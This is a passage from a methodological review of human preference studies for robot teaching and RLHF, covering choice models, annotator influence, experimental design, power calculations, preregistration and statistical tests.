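Lyu and colleagues changed what people could see. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) instead changed how people chose between the short clips they saw. People consider where the robot is heading as well as the rewards within each clip. The usual choice model assumes that they only add up those rewards, a sum called the partial return, and tend to choose the clip with the higher total.

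In an alternative model, people judge a clip by how good the robot's decisions were. The model measures this with the clip's regret, which is the reward the robot gave up by not acting as well as possible. This is different from the regret used earlier to score a learned reward function.

The two models can disagree. In the game the researchers used, a vehicle drives across a grid to a goal. In a simple version, each move costs 1 point, collecting a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 44. Here are two clips of three moves each:

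| Clip | Points in the clip | Best possible points afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away from the goal and collects a coin on the last move | −2 | 41 | 39 | 5 |
| Drives towards the goal | −3 | 47 | 44 | 0 |

Partial return favours the first clip by 1 point, and regret favours the second by 5. If a person chooses the second clip and the program uses partial return, it may wrongly learn that coins are bad. Both models favour the same clip when the clips have the same start and run until the task ends, which is another reason to show whole movements.

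A third model, change in expected return, measures how much the vehicle's prospects improve or worsen over the clip, including the points it has already collected. If clips have the same start and chance is not involved, this model ranks them exactly as regret does. In one version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to a random place. Far from the goal, entering a tunnel was a good decision even if the vehicle came out somewhere worse. A clip with that outcome rates well under regret because the decision was good, but worse under change in expected return because the vehicle was unlucky.

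Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the game's points, so they knew the correct reward. They then tried three ways of bringing answers closer to a chosen model:

- **Showing the numbers.** Each clip appeared with its partial return or its regret. This is only a proof of concept, since a real study wouldn't know the rewards.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate a simple score for the model, practised with feedback, and then answered a question that named the score, such as "which path has the highest score so far?"
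- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the chosen model's prediction, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence. The experiment in which participants were shown the numbers had about 40 people per group, while the other experiments had only 9 or 10.

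| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then answering about a different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing people the numbers and training them each had a large effect on how well partial return matched their answers. Training had less effect on how well regret matched them, partly because regret already matched more answers than partial return did when nothing was done to influence people. This was true in every experiment in the table, although partial return is the more common assumption. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, and participants trained in it found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult calculation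 and then a second game tired them out.

Rewording the question is the easiest method to apply, but its effects are the least predictable. It added about 10 percentage points for partial return and nothing for regret. In the game with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage answers based on change in expected return. It did not significantly change how well answers fitted that model, but it made them fit regret significantly better. The significance tests in these experiments treat several hundred answers from about ten people as independent observations, so they probably overstate the certainty of the smaller effects.

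Training people to answer as a model assumes doesn't make up for uninformative questions. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers often failed to produce good driving. Most clips had the same number of moves, so adding a point to the reward for every move would usually raise the totals of both clips in a pair equally. The answers therefore couldn't show whether moving lost or earned points, and a vehicle that earns points by moving can keep earning them by never finishing. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one clip reached the goal early.

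### Cleaner data or shaped answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how a person expresses their reward function, but not the reward function itself. This is a reasonable interpretation of these experiments, because everyone had learned the same points, and each group's answers best fitted the model that group had learned. If the training had only helped people understand the points, their answers should have fitted both models better.

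But the researchers also told people what to answer. They instructed the partial-return group to choose a path without considering whether the van looked likely to score more later. Participants then rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The regret group averaged 6.3, while the partial-return group averaged only 4.2, meaning they agreed with their rule about half the time.

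Which interpretation is right depends on what the instruction changes. Asking people to judge only what happens in the clip sets a convention that a program can be designed to account for, but telling them that power use matters changes what the study is meant to measure. Because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the reward, their experiments can't show how such training would affect preferences people already have.

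People may not start a study with settled preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences on the spot from whatever stands out. In ratings of how harmful AI-related prompts were, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete options is often easier than giving an opinion on an abstract question, so choices between robot movements may be more stable. Still, the participant who stopped minding knocked-over cans was working out his preference as he went along.

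They also point out that checking whether a rater's answers are consistent can't reveal a misunderstanding. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and so will someone who always takes a "better" robot movement to mean a faster one. To find such misunderstandings, researchers have to ask people afterwards what they were looking for, as Lyu and colleagues did. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that if human feedback is treated as a survey, developers must be much more transparent about how they collect it. For a robot study, that means publishing the exact question, instructions, practice examples and camera view along with the answers.

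### Procedures during the session

Practice queries teach people the controls and let them see a range of movements before their answers count. However, telling people which practice answers are correct trains them to answer in a particular way. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this deliberately, but a study of people's own preferences should avoid it.

Replay helps people catch details they missed. De Heuvel and colleagues prevented it so that everyone saw each movement once, but this meant that someone who was briefly distracted could record a preference without having seen the whole movement. Letting people rotate the scene helps them judge depth, but two people may then judge different views. A sensible compromise is to start everyone from the same view, allow both replay and rotation, and record how people use them.

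Researchers should also randomise which movement appears on the left or plays first. If someone tends to pick the left when unsure and one method's movements always appear there, the habit will look like a preference for that method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order and also gave the learning program a second copy of each answer with the two clips swapped, so it couldn't learn to favour a position. Answers given out of habit still add noise to the data even with both steps.

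Attention checks can remove many participants. Wallkotter and colleagues recruited 26% more participants than they needed in one experiment because of failed checks in earlier work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed anyone who scored poorly on a quiz about the game or preferred a path that ended by hitting a sheep, the worst outcome. This excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the rewording experiment.

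In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 18 of the 38 people in the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of the 11 in the regret group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training. They also set the pass mark after looking at the distribution of scores. It would be safer to set it in advance, test people before assigning them to groups, and report the results with and without the exclusions. The sheep check makes sense when everyone has learned the same reward, but not when people are expressing their own preferences, where a factual question, such as which movement touched the table, would be better.

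Breaks are best scheduled at fixed points, so that their timing doesn't give participants feedback on their answers. In FARPLS, the suggestion to rest appeared after an inconsistent answer, which also revealed to participants that they had contradicted themselves.

Finally, researchers should record how long people take to answer, which *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes takes almost no extra effort to collect. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, so *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time as a sign of preference strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add useful information specifically when preferences are strong. This makes sense because a person who almost always picks the same option reveals little about the strength of the preference by picking it again. But response times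 also depend on the length of the movement, distraction and practice. Lyu and colleagues' participants got faster during the session, so a quick answer near the end may reflect familiarity rather than a strong preference.

### Repeated queries and the noise ceiling

Repeated queries show how consistent people are, and from this researchers can estimate the noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any model could achieve. Suppose a person gives their usual answer with probability a, and slips are independent and equally likely on every query. Two answers to the same query match if the person gives the usual answer both times or slips both times:

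repeat agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If a is 0.9, the agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. To work backwards from an observed agreement, solve for a:

a = (1 + √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

If people give the same answer 82% of the time, the best achievable accuracy is 90%, because even a model that always predicts a person's usual answer is wrong when the person slips. A learned reward with 85% accuracy is then only 5 percentage points below the maximum. By the same formula, the maximum in Lyu and colleagues' study would be 88% without aids and 94% with FARPLS.

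But slips are rarely equally likely on every query. Suppose people are certain about 64% of queries and toss a coin on the other 36%. They will again agree with themselves 82% of the time, because half of the coin tosses match. The best possible model is now right on all the certain queries and half of the others, so the ceiling is 82%. Other mixtures of easy and hard queries give ceilings between 82% and 90%, so the formula gives an upper limit.

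When a study repeats queries, people who remember their first answer and give it again will seem more reliable than they are, which makes the estimated ceiling too high. Researchers can reduce this effect by leaving many queries between a query and its repeat. They should also swap the left and right options in the repeat, since someone who always picks the left would otherwise appear perfectly consistent.

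The estimate also needs many repeats. With ten repeats from each of ten people, an observed agreement of 82% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. The ceiling could then lie between about 85% and 94%, even if both assumptions hold.

A ceiling applies only to the display and instructions used for the repeats. For the 69% agreement between VR and the video from above, the formula gives a ceiling of 81% for a model that doesn't know which display a person used. If people do prefer straighter paths on a screen, a model that knows the display could do better.

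## Choosing participants, conditions and sample size

Researchers can repeat queries to measure how much one person's answers vary. When they compare ways of teaching a robot, they also have to allow for differences between people, because some people teach well with any method and others struggle with all of them. In a within-subjects design, every participant tries every method, while in a between-subjects design, each participant tries only one and researchers compare the groups.

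### The same people or separate groups

Suppose three people each teach a robot with two methods. The learned rewards score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with the first method and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 with the second. Scores differ by as much as 0.4 between people, but each person scores 0.1 higher with the first method. A within-subjects design reveals this difference because it compares each person with themselves. If six different people had produced the same scores, three per method, the difference could easily be due to chance in who was assigned to each method.

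This sensitivity helps explain why many of the studies described so far found significant differences with only 10 to 25 people. Hoffman and Zhao (2020), in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction*, say that researchers often prefer within-subjects designs for this reason. The drawback is that one condition can affect the next, because people get used to the robot, get better at judging its movements, and get tired. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) recommends training people beforehand in the controls, the robot's abilities and the task, so that they learn less during the trials. But training lengthens the session, and each extra condition adds to boredom and fatigue.

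Training doesn't help when a study measures a lasting change in its participants. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) tested whether feedback helps people understand how to teach a virtual robot. Anyone who gained that understanding in one condition would have kept it in the next, so the study used three separate groups of 50 people.

### Six orders for three methods

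Counterbalancing means giving different people the conditions in different orders, so that no method always comes first or last. Three methods, A, B and C, have six possible orders. Using only ABC, BCA and CAB puts each method in every position once, but B directly follows A in two of those orders and A never directly follows B. If trying A first helps people with B, the comparison will favour B. With four methods, four well-chosen orders avoid this problem. York University's *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* explains that an odd number of methods cannot be balanced this way with only as many orders as methods, so three methods need all six orders.

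Tasks also need to be balanced across methods. If everyone teaches the robot to carry a mug with method A and a bowl with method B, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the method or from the object. Repeating one task with every method avoids this, but people then know the task better each time. The table shows how to balance three methods and three tasks at once.

| Participant | First | Second | Third |
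|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, mug | B, bowl | C, knife |
| 2 | C, knife | B, bowl | A, mug |
| 3 | B, knife | C, mug | A, bowl |
| 4 | A, bowl | C, mug | B, knife |
| 5 | C, bowl | A, knife | B, mug |
| 6 | B, mug | A, knife | C, bowl |

Each method appears twice in each position and twice with each task, and each task appears twice in each position. The number of participants should be a multiple of six, and researchers should assign participants to rows at random. Pairing methods with tasks at random, as in the FLEX study, can easily give one method more than its share of hard tasks when there are only 12 participants.

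Counterbalancing can't fix a carry-over that works in only one direction. Suppose a robot learns a reward that scores 0.8 when it explains its questions and 0.6 when it doesn't. People who have already heard the explanations remember what to look for, so the robot reaches 0.75 with them even when it stops explaining. The measured benefit of explaining is 0.2 for people who start without explanations and 0.05 for people who start with them. The average is 0.125, although a new user would gain 0.2. If this happened in Merker and colleagues' study, where all 12 participants tried conditions with and without explanations, the true benefit was larger than the measured one.

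Hoffman and Zhao advise researchers always to test for order effects, but with a dozen participants such a test will detect only the largest. Researchers can avoid order effects by comparing only the first method each participant tried, but this turns the study into a small between-subjects one.

### Calculating the number of people

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers can work out in five steps how many people they need, illustrated here with a study that compares two teaching methods.

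1. Choose one main measure and one test. Here these are normalised reward and a two-sided test at the 5% level, which will wrongly report a difference in 5% of studies where none exists.
2. Choose the smallest difference worth detecting, for example 0.1.
3. Estimate how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the standardised difference, d, is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.
4. Choose the power. The usual 80% means accepting that the study will miss a real difference of this size one time in five.
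5. Calculate the number of people.

For separate groups, the approximate formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With d = 0.5, the formula gives 63 participants per group. An exact calculation, which accounts for the standard deviation being estimated from the data, gives 64 per group, or 128 in total.

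In a within-subjects design, the sample size depends on how much the difference between a person's two scores varies. The standard deviation of that difference is 0.2 × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two scores. If r is 0.5, the standard deviation is again 0.2. The sample-size formula loses its factor of 2 because there is only one group, and the exact answer is 34 people in all. If r is 0.8, meaning that people who do well with one method usually do well with the other, 15 people are enough. If the scores are uncorrelated, the study needs 65.

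| Standardised difference | Separate groups, total | Same people, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 788 | 199 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 34 | 10 |

A study in which ten people try both methods can therefore reliably detect only differences of about 1.0 or more. If the true difference is 0.5, the study will detect it 29% of the time, and will then overestimate it, because with ten people only an observed difference of at least 0.72 is significant. Small studies that report large improvements may have found something real, but the improvement is probably smaller than reported.

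Hindemith and colleagues compared star ratings with choices using separate groups of 15 participants. For groups of that size, Hoffman and Zhao give a power of only 26% to detect a difference of 0.5.

The hardest part of choosing a sample size is guessing the size of the difference in advance. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) describes three sources for this guess, each with a flaw. Published studies tend to overstate differences, since journals prefer significant results. Pilot studies are too small to give a stable estimate. Conventional labels such as "medium" mean different things for different statistics. The paper recommends a cautious guess.

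They also give an example in which a difference of 0.46 requires 152 people in two groups but only 40 in a within-subjects design. Using 0.46 for both designs is correct only if participants' scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5. If the scores were uncorrelated, the within-subjects study would need almost twice as many people.

Researchers then need to adjust the sample size for the rest of the design. A study that compares all three pairs among three methods needs a stricter test for each pair, which raises the required number of participants from 34 to about 45. If the researchers expect to exclude 10% of participants, they should recruit 50, and rounding up to 54 puts nine participants in each row of the counterbalancing table.

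### A calculation checked by simulation

In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026), participants worked with two robots on a shop task and a medical task. They were in four separate groups, which differed in whether one of the robots confirmed what it had understood or acted at once, and in whether it understood requests correctly or misread them. Every participant did both tasks.

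No sample-size formula exists for the statistical model the researchers planned to use, so they used one for ordinary regression, in the free program G\*Power, as an approximation, which gave 27 participants. They then estimated the number by simulation, generating many artificial data sets and counting how often the analysis found the effect. This gave 28, and they recruited 32, or eight per group.

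The agreement suggests that the approximation was good enough. But both calculations depend on an effect size that the researchers assumed from earlier work, and it was optimistic. They entered 0.25 on the scale for regression, which they describe as medium to large and which corresponds to a standardised difference of about 1 between two equal groups. On the scale for comparing group averages, 0.25 corresponds to a standardised difference of 0.5, which would need 128 people. They also planned a one-sided test, and the two-sided version of their formula gives 34 people.

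Zhang and colleagues' sample of 32 was enough to show that people felt much less mutual understanding with a robot that misread them (p < 0.001), but the study's non-significant results deserve less weight. The researchers call the work exploratory and interviewed every participant, which is a sensible use of such a small sample.

### Why more queries can't replace more people

A robot-teaching study can collect thousands of answers from ten people, which makes it look larger than it is. Suppose one method improves held-out accuracy by different amounts for different people, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each person's accuracy is also uncertain because it comes from a limited number of test queries. If accuracy is around 80%, the uncertainty in the average improvement is:

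| People | Test queries per method, per person | Total per method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.6 |

The last two rows have the same number of answers, but the study with more people is twice as precise. Even with unlimited queries, a study of ten people could not bring the standard error below 3.2, because the extra answers would only describe those ten people more exactly. More queries help when each person answers very few, as in the mini-golf study, which had five test questions, but beyond that researchers learn more by recruiting another person.

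### Small samples and Fischer's objection

Bartlett and colleagues reviewed 68 papers reporting experiments on people, drawn from two human-robot interaction conferences in 2019 and 2020. Only five reported a power analysis, and three of those had done it before collecting data. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of whether findings about people and robots can be replicated, reports typical sample sizes from four literature surveys, with medians from 21 to 37 participants.

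Some researchers calculate power after a study, using the difference they observed. Bartlett and colleagues explain that this adds little, because a large p-value always produces low power. Simulating new samples from a study's results can still show how power varies between measures. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimated that experiments with 25 participants would clearly support its hypothesis about combining two kinds of communication only 41% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, power reached 90% for perceived efficiency when the task was difficult.

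Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, disagrees that larger samples should be the priority. Fischer objects that the primer's example of 64 people per condition would almost rule out studies outside the laboratory, since many workplaces have fewer than 64 employees and a school class has 20 to 30 pupils. Researchers would be left with laboratory volunteers who like new technology and have set aside an hour for a robot, and a precise result from them may not apply to other people. Fischer also doubts that replication should be the field's main concern, because many findings would change with the people, the task or the setting.

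Hoffman and Zhao write in their primer that they don't mean to discount other kinds of research, and that researchers who can't meet a standard should say so and discuss the consequences. Bartlett and colleagues accept small studies of people who are hard to recruit, such as the very old, if the report gives the statistical power and draws cautious conclusions. The figure of 64 applies to studies that compare separate groups and look for a difference of 0.5, so it isn't a general requirement.

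Detecting large effects takes far fewer people. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used an online video study to plan a real-world study of whether people help a robot that asks for help. It estimated that 22 people would give 95% power to detect a difference between a robot that used speech and body language and one that used neither. A study of that size would be feasible in a corridor or a shop, and it would be large enough provided people react to a real robot as strongly as they do to a video.

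Fischer is right that a large laboratory sample can't show how well a robot will work in a home, but a realistic setting doesn't make a small field study more precise. For robot teaching, a reasonable plan would be to compare methods in the laboratory with enough people to detect a modest difference, then try the best one in a few homes to see what didn't show up in the laboratory.

### Who takes part

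Most participants in these studies are students or staff at a university, usually the researchers' own. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), 15 people from Arizona State University, 13 of them men, corrected simulated robots. *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026) recruited participants with flyers on a campus, and all 36 whose data it analysed rated their experience with computers 7 out of 7.

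Participants' experience matters because those who know how learning algorithms work may answer to suit the algorithm, for example by choosing informative demonstrations or keeping their answers artificially consistent. Of the 26 people who taught a robot in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), ten had extensive experience of machine learning and eight had none. With this mixture, researchers can look for signs that a method works only for experts, though groups of ten and eight are too small to settle the question. Asking participants about their experience takes only a minute. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), participants rated their machine-learning experience from 1 to 5 and said whether they had interacted with a robot before.

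Screening can narrow a sample further. Zhang and colleagues used three questions to exclude people with strongly negative attitudes towards robots, who might have found the session distressing. The results therefore don't cover these people, who may be less forgiving when a robot misunderstands them.

Online recruitment reaches people of more ages and backgrounds, quickly and at low cost. Hoffman and Zhao caution that online participants may be multitasking, and that some take part in dozens of studies a day. Online participants also watch a video instead of meeting a robot, which matters less for preference queries, since many laboratory studies show videos or simulations too. The University of Chicago guide *How Many Participants Should I Recruit?* suggests aiming for 90% to 95% power online, compared with 80% in person.

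An online participant could also have an AI agent answer the queries. Repeated queries may not expose this, because a program can be more consistent than a person, and a capable agent could pass many attention checks. If the agent's answers follow widely shared preferences, they would make people's preferences look more alike than they are. One precaution is to have a smaller group answer the same queries in person and compare the two sets of answers.

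### Exclusions and preregistration

Studies with real robots can lose participants to robot failures and questionnaire errors. *Meet My Sidekick!* recruited 45 people and excluded nine for these reasons. Losing a fifth of the sample reduces statistical power but need not bias the comparison if failures are equally likely in every condition. If one method crashes more often, excluding the affected participants hides a fault in that method.

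The same problem arises when researchers exclude people for how they taught. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), 48 people worked with a robot in virtual reality. Some could give feedback whenever they liked, while others gave it when the system prompted them. The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. But when someone is free to give feedback and never does, that is important evidence about that way of teaching. It would be better to count the robot as having learned nothing from that person, and to report the results without them as a secondary analysis.

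Researchers can guard against convenient decisions of this kind by preregistering the study, which means publishing the plan in a dated public record before they collect data. Hoffman and Zhao say a plan usually contains the hypotheses, materials, procedure, sample size, exclusion rules and statistical tests. The plan for a robot-teaching study should also specify the main measure of learning, the number of queries, how the program chooses them and which answers to hold out for testing.

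The main measure is especially important because there are many to choose from. *Crisis Ahead?* calculates that if researchers compare two equally good methods on five independent measures, there is a 23% chance that at least one difference will be significant at the 5% level. Measures such as accuracy and reward correlation tend to rise and fall together, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

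The plan should also say when recruitment stops. If there is no real difference, researchers who test after every ten people, up to 50, and stop at the first significant result will still find one about 14% of the time. A study can also fall short of its planned number. *MOFU* (2025), a study of a fluffy robot, needed 128 people for one online experiment but recruited fewer because the recruitment platform required equal numbers in every condition. The paper reports both the target and the shortfall, so readers can take the smaller sample into account.

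Researchers who preregister a study can still explore their data. Preregistration lets readers see which findings the researchers predicted and which they came across while exploring. The exploratory findings need a new study to confirm them.

### Ethics approval and repeating a study

Ethics approval can take weeks or months, so researchers need to have the procedure ready well before they recruit anyone. Sample size is also partly an ethical matter. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a study too small to answer its question uses people's time for little benefit, while one larger than necessary wastes time and money.

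A robot-teaching study can use a robot that only appears to learn, but this means deceiving participants and limits what the study can show. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), researchers told 60 people that a robot arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. The arm actually followed fixed movements, so the researchers could control how competent it seemed. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers paid everyone the maximum amount and told them the truth afterwards. This seems fair to participants, and the design suits a study of how people correct robots, but it couldn't show whether those corrections would teach a robot anything.

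Published papers usually leave out some of what other researchers need to repeat a study. Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues propose a standard format for reports in *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*. Replication is also difficult because many robots are expensive or one of a kind. Studies based on preference queries are easier to repeat, because researchers can publish the recorded trajectories and others can show them to new people without owning the robot. If the robot chose each question based on earlier answers, others also need the program, its settings and the full set of trajectories it could choose from, since each new person's answers would lead to different questions. Publishing every participant's answers in their original order, under an anonymous number, would also let others check the analysis.

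*Crisis Ahead?* reports three attempts by Ullman and colleagues to repeat one of their own studies, which had 42 participants and a result they doubted. They repeated it with a different robot and 140 people, with the same robot and 200 people, and online with 396 people. None of the three attempts reproduced most of the original results, and the researchers concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

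## Analysing choices and accuracy scores

Counting answers instead of people can produce a false positive. If ten people each answer 100 preference queries, statistical software will treat the 1,000 answers as independent observations unless the researcher specifies otherwise. But one person's answers are correlated. Someone who finds the robot's movements hard to read will be hard to predict on many queries, and someone with a clear and simple preference will be easy to predict on most of them.

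### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is what counts as one independent observation in a statistical test. In most robot-teaching studies it should be a person, because the researchers want to know what would happen with other people, not with more answers from the same participants.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates the mistake with ten rats in two groups, each rat measured on three days. A test that treats the 30 measurements as independent gives t = 2.1 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.045. The t value is the difference between the groups' averages divided by its standard error, and the degrees of freedom are the number of independent observations minus the number of averages estimated from them. With ten rats in two groups, there are only 8 degrees of freedom, and the same t gives p = 0.069. Lazic found this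 mistake in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal and suspected it in another 36%.

Readers can often tell from the degrees of freedom alone whether an analysis mistakenly counted answers instead of people. Merker and colleagues reported F(1,11) for 12 people who tried every condition, and 11 is correct for comparing two averages within 12 people. A second number in the hundreds would have meant that they had treated each answer as a separate person.

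How much 1,000 answers are worth depends on how alike one person's answers are, compared with answers from different people. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this on a scale from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). If each person gives m answers, the effective number of independent answers is:

effective number = total answers / (1 + ρ × (m − 1))

The quantity in brackets is called the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on whole groups of students, notes that ρ usually lies between 0 and 0.20. The table applies the formula to ten people who each give 100 answers and a robot that predicts 80% of those answers correctly.

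| ρ | Effective number of answers | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 168 | 6.0 |
| 0.20 | 48 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 24.8 |

A correlation of 0.05 looks negligible, but it removes more than four-fifths of the apparent sample.

Cross-validation can inflate the count further. Bobu and colleagues scored each person on 50 random splits of the same 100 preference answers. Any two of the training sets, with 70 answers each, share about 49, so the 50 scores are far from independent. *Cross-validation failure* (2017), which simulated brain-imaging studies, found that applying the usual formula to 50 random splits gives error bars only 0.26 times as wide as they should be. A reported margin of 2 percentage points should be nearly 8. Splitting the data into five non-overlapping test sets doesn't solve the problem, because the training sets still overlap.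 In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), 95% intervals calculated that way contained the true value only 55% of the time.

There is a correction, which adds the ratio of test data to training data when calculating the standard error:

standard error = SD of the differences × √(1/number of splits + test size/training size)

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 50 differences between two algorithms average 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The uncorrected test gives t = 4.42 and p < 0.0001. If each test set is one-ninth the size of its training set, the correction lowers t to 1.73 and raises p to about 0.09. According to the guide, the correction is approximate and "does not create independent data". In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, corrected intervals still contained the true value only about 76% of the time.

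Retraining the same network from different random starting points, or seeds, doesn't add participants either, but it is useful for showing how much the result depends on chance in training. The safest procedure is to average over splits and seeds so that each person has one score per method, and then compare people. Bobu and colleagues appear to have done this, since their degrees of freedom are far too low for them to have counted splits as separate observations.

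### Paired and unpaired tests

Suppose ten people each teach a robot with an old method and a new one. The new method raises held-out accuracy by 0.05 on average. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.06 across people under each method, and people's scores under the two methods have a correlation of 0.8.

An unpaired t-test treats the 20 scores as if they came from 20 different people. Its standard error is √(0.06²/10 + 0.06²/10), or 0.027. A paired t-test uses only the ten gains, one per person. Their standard deviation is 0.06 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.038, so the standard error is 0.038/√10, or 0.012.

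| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average gain | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| t | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Degrees of freedom | 18 | 9 |
| p | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gain | −0.006 to 0.106 | 0.023 to 0.077 |

On the same data, only the paired test gives a significant result, because the unpaired test treats differences between people as noise.

A paired test needs a slightly larger t to reach significance because it has fewer degrees of freedom. With ten participants who each try both methods, it has 9 and an unpaired test has 18, so t must exceed 2.26 rather than 2.10 at the 5% level. If people's two scores were uncorrelated, t would be the same in both tests, and the paired test would be slightly less likely to reach significance. If the scores were negatively correlated, so that people who did well with one method tended to do badly with the other, the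 paired t would be smaller. When the same people tried both methods, the test should still be paired, whether that strengthens or weakens the result.

### SIRL's test statistics

Bobu and colleagues scored each person's preference answers under both the similarity embedding and a random one, then tested the difference with three analyses of variance (ANOVAs). They report F(1,18) values of 6.02, 4.75 and 16.11. The 18 degrees of freedom equal twenty scores minus two averages, which matches an unpaired analysis. As the paper describes the study, each person was scored under both embeddings, so a paired analysis with 9 degrees of freedom would fit better.

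The published test seems to count ten people twice. Whether the proper test would weaken the evidence depends on the correlation between each person's two scores, which the paper doesn't give. The table shows what p would be for three possible correlations, assuming that scores varied equally under the two embeddings.

| Preference answers | Published F(1,18) | Published p | Paired p, correlation −0.3 | Paired p, correlation 0 | Paired p, correlation 0.5 |
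|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 6.02 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| Real, person left out of embedding training | 4.75 | 0.043 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Simulated | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.003 | < 0.001 |

A positive correlation seems more likely, because any embedding will better predict people who answer more consistently. A paired test would then probably have strengthened the result. This would be quick to check with the original scores, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

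The third row has the largest F, but it comes from ten simulated reward functions, so it doesn't show how results vary between people.

Pairing also can't correct for everyone's score in the first row depending on the same embedding. If that embedding happened to turn out unusually well, all ten scores would rise together. This weakness is clearest in the test for feature prediction error, which compares one shared embedding with the random one (p < 0.0001). Bobu and colleagues don't state what they counted as an observation. If they counted test trajectories, the result shows that this embedding would also predict height and distance better than the random one on further trajectories from the same simulator, but not that another ten people's answers would produce an equally good embedding. To test that, researchers would need to train several embeddings on separate groups of people and compare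 them with several random networks.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends mostly on what each person contributes to the data:

| Each person contributes | Test |
|---|---|
| One score for each of two methods | Paired t-test |
| The same, but with skewed or bounded scores | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| One score for each of three or more methods | Repeated-measures ANOVA, then paired comparisons |
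| One choice between two robots | Exact binomial test |
| Many choices, or many answers scored right or wrong | Logistic mixed-effects model |

A paired t-test works well when the differences between each person's two scores are roughly symmetrically distributed and none is extreme. With ten people, a single extreme difference can dominate both the average and the standard error.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test limits this influence by comparing the total ranks of the gains and losses instead of their sizes. Suppose seven of eight people teach a robot better with a new method. If the eighth person's loss is the smallest of the eight differences, p = 0.016, but if it is the largest, p = 0.195. Tung and colleagues chose this test for reward correlations because these can't exceed 1 and are not normally distributed. The test isn't suitable for very small groups. With five people, p can't fall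 below 0.06 even if all five improve.

Some researchers check the data before choosing a statistical test. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), a study of how people and robots can share a physical task, tested whether scores were normally distributed, then used ANOVA and t-tests for scores that passed and rank-based tests for those that clearly failed. With few participants, such a check misses all but severe departures from normality. *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication* (2025) instead chose tests by type of measure, using ANOVA for its multi-item usability scale and rank-based tests for single ratings, accuracy and efficiency. This approach is preferable because researchers can write the rule into a preregistered plan.

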